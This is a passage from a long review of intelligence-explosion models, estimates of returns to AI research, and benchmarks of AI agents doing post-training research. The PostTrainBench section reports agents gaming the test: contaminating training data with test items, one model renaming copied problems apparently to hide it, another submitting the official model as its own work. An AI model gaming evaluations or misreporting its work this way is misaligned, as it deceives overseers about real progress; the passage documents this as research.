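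Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gets a similar result from a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to compare the research productivity gained when a small improvement in AI capability feeds back into research with the productivity lost as problems get harder. When the number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More researchers and compute make each cycle more productive, but no amount of either can make a gain multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 2 and a cycle lasts three months, the effect of a gain at most doubles every three months.

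These results limit what anyone can infer from a graph of AI progress. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would not lead to a singularity. Burtsev points out that a large human effort can produce rapid progress even when the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, and that progress may look ordinary at first when the loop has just become strong enough. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether an explosion is under way, because the answer depends on how returns behave later. He still counts strong measured returns as some evidence for one, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

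Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, so none of this makes fast progress safe or unlikely.

### What the models measure, and where growth ends

Strictly, A stands for efficiency in these equations, so an explosion in A would produce more AI workers rather than more capable ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Concluding that it would lead to superintelligence requires further assumptions.

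Switching from a measure to its logarithm can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it has a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. Other choices of measure matter a great deal. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which could become infinite on a particular date, but that would only mean the system had reached 100% reliability on that kind of task. He makes a similar point about a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR, the length in human working hours of the tasks that an AI completes half the time. Even an AI with an infinite score might be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas.

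Efficiency may be a measure of this sort. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord says it is unclear whether AI trained this way would become good at work that a computer can't check, even with unlimited compute. If it wouldn't, efficiency could explode without producing superintelligence, in the sense of AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

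The process must also end somewhere, and Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips may reach a limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach one far below what another kind of algorithm could achieve. Training data may lack what certain skills require. The first AI to improve itself may also have a weakness that stalls the process early. Growth would stop at the first ceiling it reached, so an explosion would not necessarily produce anything close to perfect intelligence.

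Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is especially likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model within seconds, but such changes soon run out of room unless the model improves too. Better training methods take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. If ability rises by a constant factor in each generation, he expects the following course:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth, as they do now.
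2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The mathematics doesn't determine whether AI would pass the threshold for superintelligence before the last stage. Burtsev has to choose a position for the threshold, and for illustration puts AGI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Research is then about one-sixth as productive at superintelligence as at AGI, not counting any help from AI. If the ceiling were much further away, the step from AGI to superintelligence would be easy.

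### Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put numbers into a model of this kind in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. This is a demanding definition of full automation. A company could also automate all its research with AI that was only slightly more productive than its staff, but its initial progress would be much slower.

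The equation is the one derived above with compute for experiments added. Researchers need both labour and experiments, and the stock of chips is fixed, so extra labour helps less than it did in the simple model. If α is the weight of labour, r becomes λ × α ÷ β. With the central values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2. The simulation draws its inputs at random from four ranges:

- The initial speed-up of software progress from full automation is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
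- The returns to research effort are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They fall as software improves and reach zero at the limit.
- The room for improvement is between 6 and 16 years' worth of AI progress at recent rates.
- The effect of adding parallel labour, λ × α, is between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that 900 times as much labour would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. If half of all progress comes from software, their typical answer of 5 implies that software progress alone would be 10 times faster. The same researchers gave higher figures when they estimated each source of speed-up separately, and a simple economic calculation gives 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

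Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI software could become by starting from human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, by one estimate, and training the first fully automated researchers might take 10^28, so software could perhaps become 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. Forethought then adds a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 because human learning is itself inefficient. The brain gets little data for its size, for example, and spends most of its time on things unrelated to AI research. Forethought calls this a massive uncertainty.

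The simulation gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. The chance of three years of progress within four months is about 40%. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, so three years of it would require six years' worth of software progress. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain each new model hardly changes the results. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years in one rises to about 30%, but Forethought attributes the increase to more favourable inputs.

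The headline estimates depend more on the initial speed-up, or how much 900 times the labour would help on the first day, than on the feedback loop. If software progress became six times faster and stayed at that speed, there would be three years of AI progress in one year without further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one would require a speed-up of 20. Given the range that the simulation uses, the initial speed-up is above six in 60% of cases and above 20 in 17%, which is almost the same as the final results. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and has fallen below 1 by a sixth of the way to the limit, so the acceleration doesn't last long.

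A few years of progress might be enough to reach superintelligence. Forethought points out that three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. It also uses a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. Each of these AIs would then surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one. If so, three years of progress would bring AI well past the best AI researchers. It is less clear whether AI would also surpass the best surgeons and diplomats, because the model's single number for ability represents skill at AI research.

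Davidson and Houlden say that they do not put much faith in the specific numbers. They assume smooth trends, with no breakthrough or sudden halt, and do not model how AI would find improvements. They leave out any growth in compute, which makes the results too low, and any pause for safety checks or legal review, which makes them too high.

### Objections to the standard model

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain from better algorithms. At recent rates that is about one year of progress, so on their view the whole explosion would produce less progress than Forethought expects from a typical year of it. The dispute is mainly about facts, such as how far experiments limit research. In Forethought's equation, extra labour can partly make up for even the most severe shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments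 are instead strict complements, like drivers and cars, extra labour soon becomes useless.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI objects to the standard treatment of λ because the equation sets no upper limit on what a large enough workforce can do at once. Even with λ at 0.6, the equation implies that a workforce a trillion times larger would get through a year's research in about two seconds. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps in experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to divide up tasks, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

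At any time there is therefore a limit to how many researchers can work together usefully, though better tools can raise it. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without lasting acceleration, even with r above 1.

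Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to an explosion, but warns that copies with the same blind spots may add little, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured the point at which extra copies stop helping. Trammell suggests finding it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The objection is stronger against predictions of very large speedups than against the threefold acceleration that Forethought considers likely.

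In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) of the research organisation GovAI questions whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

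The size of the human bottleneck depends on how far extra work on some tasks can compensate for less work on others. With the value Tadepalli uses for this, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise research capacity to about six times what the human researchers could do alone, and unlimited AI labour on nine-tenths of the tasks could raise it to more than 350 times. The sceptics' simple bottleneck calculation assumes no compensation, so it gives only two times for half of the tasks and ten times for nine-tenths.

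This model also drops the assumption of full automation. People always keep some share of the tasks, and an explosion is possible if that share shrinks quickly enough. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the speed of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. The simulations cover only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. They leave out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would presumably lower the figure.

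### Slower loops through chips and factories

Everything so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also models AI that designs better chips, and AI-controlled robots that make more of them. Its estimates for each loop, which it describes as very rough, are:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
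|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | about 50% | about a trillion times |
| Chip design | Changing factories and making new chips: many months | about 65% | about a million times |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 100,000 times, using energy on Earth |

Effective compute means compute multiplied by efficiency. The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build in a given time, at least while raw materials last.

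Forethought expects AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order of the table. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can generate their own data on how their staff do it. Chip designers work at other firms and pass on much of their knowledge from person to person, and their experiments are physical. Chip production needs advanced robots and a wide range of manual skills. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold gain, and a longer explosion that involves chips follows years later.

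The loops can also accelerate progress together even if neither would do so alone. Suppose that doubling the research effort in software yields 0.6 doublings of efficiency, and that doubling it in chip design yields 0.5 doublings of computing power. Both figures are below 1, so neither loop accelerates by itself. But the amount of AI labour is efficiency multiplied by computing power. If AI did all the research in both fields, each doubling of that labour would lead to 1.1 further doublings, and progress would eventually accelerate. Burtsev similarly finds that if improvements spread quickly enough between competing companies, the whole industry can have a self-amplifying loop even when no single company does. One company's data could then make the industry's loop look weaker than it is.

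*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to an economy with many research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the research and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

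This result is striking because it needs so little automation outside software. But it assumes that software research is fully automated, and Ord's objection that generation times are unlikely to shrink to nothing applies to its singularity. Davidson and colleagues find that the result survives bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, which is close to what Tadepalli requires of capability. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share authors and assumptions. Davidson and Houlden wrote this model with Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, and they also wrote Forethought's simulation. Halperin and Trammell also worked on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Nearly all of these models start from Jones's equation, so most of them will be wrong if research by AI does not follow it.

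## Estimates from past data on research effort and AI progress

If a technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For example, if algorithmic efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, and r is 2. Nobody has a good record of either quantity for AI, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of published papers.

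### Other industries

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares growth with research effort across the American economy. Thorstad relied on its analysis of Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the firms in the sample. In the economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort has fallen 41-fold.

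Ideas are "harder to find" in this sense if a constant number of researchers cannot keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, calls this an odd standard. Chips became about 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that the latest doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

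Their figures show chip density growing by a steady 35% a year, so research effort must have risen by about 6.8% a year to offset the fall in productivity. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, even though the chip industry is the most often cited example of diminishing returns. For the whole economy, r was below 1 because efficiency grew more slowly than the 4.3% a year by which research effort rose. So ideas get harder to find almost everywhere, but r can still be above or below 1. The figure for chips would be too high for a software intelligence explosion because, as Chan and colleagues note, effort in this study means all research spending, including equipment, whereas in a software explosion the stock of chips stays fixed.

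### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in each field and took the pace of progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields start at about 0.7 and 0.4, so r could well be below 1 in those fields.

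Counting a field's papers misses research that spills over from other fields. For example, language models commonly use a design feature called residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. To measure progress, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

They also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Weighted by their shares of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. That puts r just under 1. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the company, and counting it would raise the estimate.

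### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. They average the results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that nothing else slows progress. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace by one estimate. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

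This result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on r, because that difference determines the speed-up with each doubling. Ho and Whitfill say that the data are too poor to estimate either λ or β well. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ were 0.6, Forethought's central value, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months and require a millionfold gain in efficiency, compared with about 500-fold in the original calculation.

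However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Forethought's median estimate for that jump was eightfold, so most of the tenfold speed-up would come on the first day.

They also name four frictions that could slow the process down:

- diminishing returns, which r is meant to capture
- limits on compute and data
- tasks that are hard to automate
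- processes that take a long time, such as training runs

The best evidence on the last three concerns compute.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from years in which AI researchers had more and more chips, but in a software explosion only the AI workforce grows. If labour and compute combine as in Forethought's equation, r must be multiplied by the weight of labour in research. Ho and Whitfill set this weight at one-third, because compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and this lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.6. Forethought used a weight of one-half. With one-third, its central value of r would be 0.8 instead of 1.2, so in the typical case progress would slow down after the initial jump.

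Forethought's equation assumes how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

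Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

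If the elasticity is 2.58, a software explosion can happen whenever r is above 1, with no need to lower r to account for compute. If the elasticity is near zero, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because it would mean a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

An elasticity of substitution between labour and compute slightly below 1 still allows a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. This table uses the same formula to give the limits for other elasticities, and assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight.

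| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible gain from unlimited labour with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.89 | about 300 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as growth that keeps accelerating without limit. Almost any elasticity below 1 would prevent such growth, but superintelligence could still follow AGI quickly without it. A limit of 30 would still allow years of software progress within months, though a limit of 2 would not.

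The data are too weak to decide between these cases. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one-third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. The result of 2.58 is also uncertain, because it drops to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices in another way.

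Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve the methods. AIs that extrapolated better than human researchers would need fewer large experiments.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Compute may also affect the measure of progress. According to a widely used estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together made training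 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The total was still below 100 after they included published estimates for the improvements they did not test.

They found most of the missing gains by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest score, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, its advantage is about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and the new rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

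The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Small errors in the measured trend for LSTMs could also change the extrapolated result substantially. The study ends in 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning or the training of models to reason at length. Still, the smaller experiments alone show that the value of an improvement can depend on the amount of compute.

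If most past gains in efficiency appeared only because companies kept adding compute, estimates of r that credit those gains to research effort are too high for a software explosion, in which compute stays fixed. Researchers might also miss the best ideas during a software explosion, because an invention that helps only in very large models can look useless in small tests.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. An estimate of r based on these models would therefore be positive against LSTMs and zero against ordinary Transformers.

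Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest companies may have looked for improvements that worked best in large models because their compute was growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for improvements that work without more compute, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many improvements of this second kind remain to be found.

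### Data, hard tasks and slow processes

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can compensate by generating its own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. This partly applies to AI research too, because a system can change some code and measure whether training becomes faster. In biology, the feedback is slower and more expensive.

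Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of data would only slow an intelligence explosion. Automating every job with today's methods would take an enormous number of recorded examples, but a company could first use AI to find algorithms that learn from fewer. In the Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, replies that AI needs data to master that research in the first place. Forethought's argument assumes that AI can already do good AI research, so it is stronger against doubts about what happens after AI research is automated than against doubts about getting that far.

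There is less evidence on the other frictions. In models, hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow the rest. They also find no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow progress. Companies could spend less time waiting for training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training.

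### How close today's AI is to the threshold

The tenfold calculation is about a time when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. They combine three quantities:

- **The returns to research effort.** They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
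- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, and there is almost no evidence on it.

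Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large the last quantity would have to be. When r is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. For progress to continue at the same pace without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must double research effort again. This requires research effort to rise by about 15% per point, and any larger increase produces self-sustaining acceleration.

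To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop therefore seems too weak to reach the threshold, which would have required roughly a twelvefold gain.

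The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported a gain of about twofold, and METR (2026) advises caution with both figures. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Faster engineering also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research depends on compute as well as labour.

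But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. For example, if the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% in total and the other eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent gain would already be 15% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year and the rest of the calculation stayed the same. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

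| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, as used in the calibration | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All AI software, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All AI software, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

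With the highest estimate of r, a gain of 9% would be enough to reach the threshold, so it is too early to be confident that the loop is still below it. Recent research effort may have more than tripled each year, because OpenAI and others now use much more compute to run AI researchers. That would lower r and raise the threshold.

All of these ratios assume that progress is steady, which may no longer be true. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then.

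AI may have caused some of this speed-up by helping with the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research and a backlog of compute at once. OpenAI's record does not separate compute from research, so it can't settle the question. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the record also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

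### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research did accelerate by itself, other abilities might not keep up. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop runs only through narrow capabilities, the ones that help to improve AI, though broad capabilities also benefit from better algorithms.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate depends on how much they gain from each doubling of efficiency. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the last but adds 15% less to AI's ability to run a hospital. Efficiency then accelerates while progress in running hospitals slows. This could happen if hospital work required data that better algorithms could not replace. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to reach mathematics, games and much of software development, where a computer can check the answer.

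AI might also speed up only part of the work of making AI. If training a model involved two equally large computations and AI reduced one of them to almost nothing, training would take about half as much computing, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A company could measure several months of rapid acceleration without being on the way to superintelligence.

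The division between narrow and broad is a simplification, as they acknowledge. An AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help it in almost every field. But crossing the 15% threshold would not be evidence that this had happened, because the capabilities index consists of benchmarks, which mostly test work with easily checked answers.

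### Human research as a stand-in for AI research

The estimates of r describe what happened when more people did research, usually with more compute. Using them to predict a software explosion means assuming that AI researchers would add to progress in the same way and that the pattern would hold for a far larger workforce, and past data cannot test either assumption.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers if expert-level systems cost as much to run as today's, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate is based on OpenAI generating about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day, and on AI systems producing about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Economists have mostly tested the underlying growth equation under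 much slower growth, with research effort and technology increasing by a few per cent a year.

AI researchers would also differ from human ones in ways that could raise or lower r. If copies of a model share blind spots, as Trammell warns, doubling the copies might help less than doubling the staff did. But better AI means more able researchers, and the counts of papers barely capture the value of ability. If many weak researchers cannot replace a strong one, making every AI researcher more able could speed progress more than we would predict from past increases in staff.

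Experiments could measure some of this directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary both labour and compute, using AI agents instead of human teams to keep the cost down. An even cheaper method would be for the companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

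## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Experimenters can give AI systems a research task and score the result. RE-Bench, an early test from 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. METR now includes RE-Bench's tasks in a larger suite. A newer test, PostTrainBench, gives AI agents more freedom but does not test humans under the same conditions.

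### Ten hours to train a model

A language model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Companies fix this with post-training, a second stage where the model learns from example answers or from rewards. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work alone. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip, but no starter code, data or suggested method. It may not train the model on the test questions, alter the scoring or submit a different model. Each of four small models is paired with each of seven benchmarks, which makes 28 jobs.

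The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. The table shows its average scores across the four models, in per cent. The official versions are those the models' developers post-trained themselves.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling other programs correctly | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
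| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the average score, but apart from calling other programs, it did about as well as simply putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Untrained models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. On the multiple-choice science questions, they scored 8.5%, while guessing would give 25%. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily. Reaching 50% and beyond is harder, and probably requires reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model or new methods.

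The comparison with the official versions is uneven. Expert teams spent thousands of hours of chip time on those versions, but they wanted models that were good at many things, while each agent had a single target. This helps explain how agents beat the official version in three cases. In one of them, an agent got Google's Gemma model to 89% at calling other programs, against 67% for Google's own version. A fairer test would give human engineers the same ten hours, chip and narrow target.

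One run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma at programming, shows what the agents do well. The agent's first attempt, on 203,000 examples, timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the training set to 20,000 examples, fixed an error that stopped the model from loading, and had time for one more round of training. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37%, and the run cost less than five dollars in model fees.

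That is competent engineering, but the agents explored few research approaches. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. Many agents stopped hours before the deadline.

The agents also cheated. An AI reviewer flagged 23 cases in which they had contaminated their training data with test material. Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and changed the names of functions, apparently to hide the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the official version of the model as its own work after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues replaced the score of each flagged run with that of the untrained model, but they warn that the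 reviewer may have missed some cases or flagged innocent ones. In a laboratory where AI did all the research, undetected cheating of this kind would make progress look faster than it was.

Scores rose quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 within about six months. Both figures are now old, and *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) compares agents running much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that improved results by giving the agent a more structured workflow. One of them, AutoTrainess, has the agent plan, prepare data, train and evaluate in separate stages. According to *TrainExplorer*, AutoTrainess's design draws on human expertise in training models, so part of any gain is due to the people who wrote the procedure.

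RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks so that a model can learn the skill of post-training. This is possible because a computer can score every attempt. For the same reason, AI may improve at such tests faster than at the rest of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separated narrow from broad capabilities with this possibility in mind.

### METR's time horizon

PostTrainBench covers one kind of work. METR puts many kinds of task on a single scale, the time a human expert needs to do them. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to calculate it:

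1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
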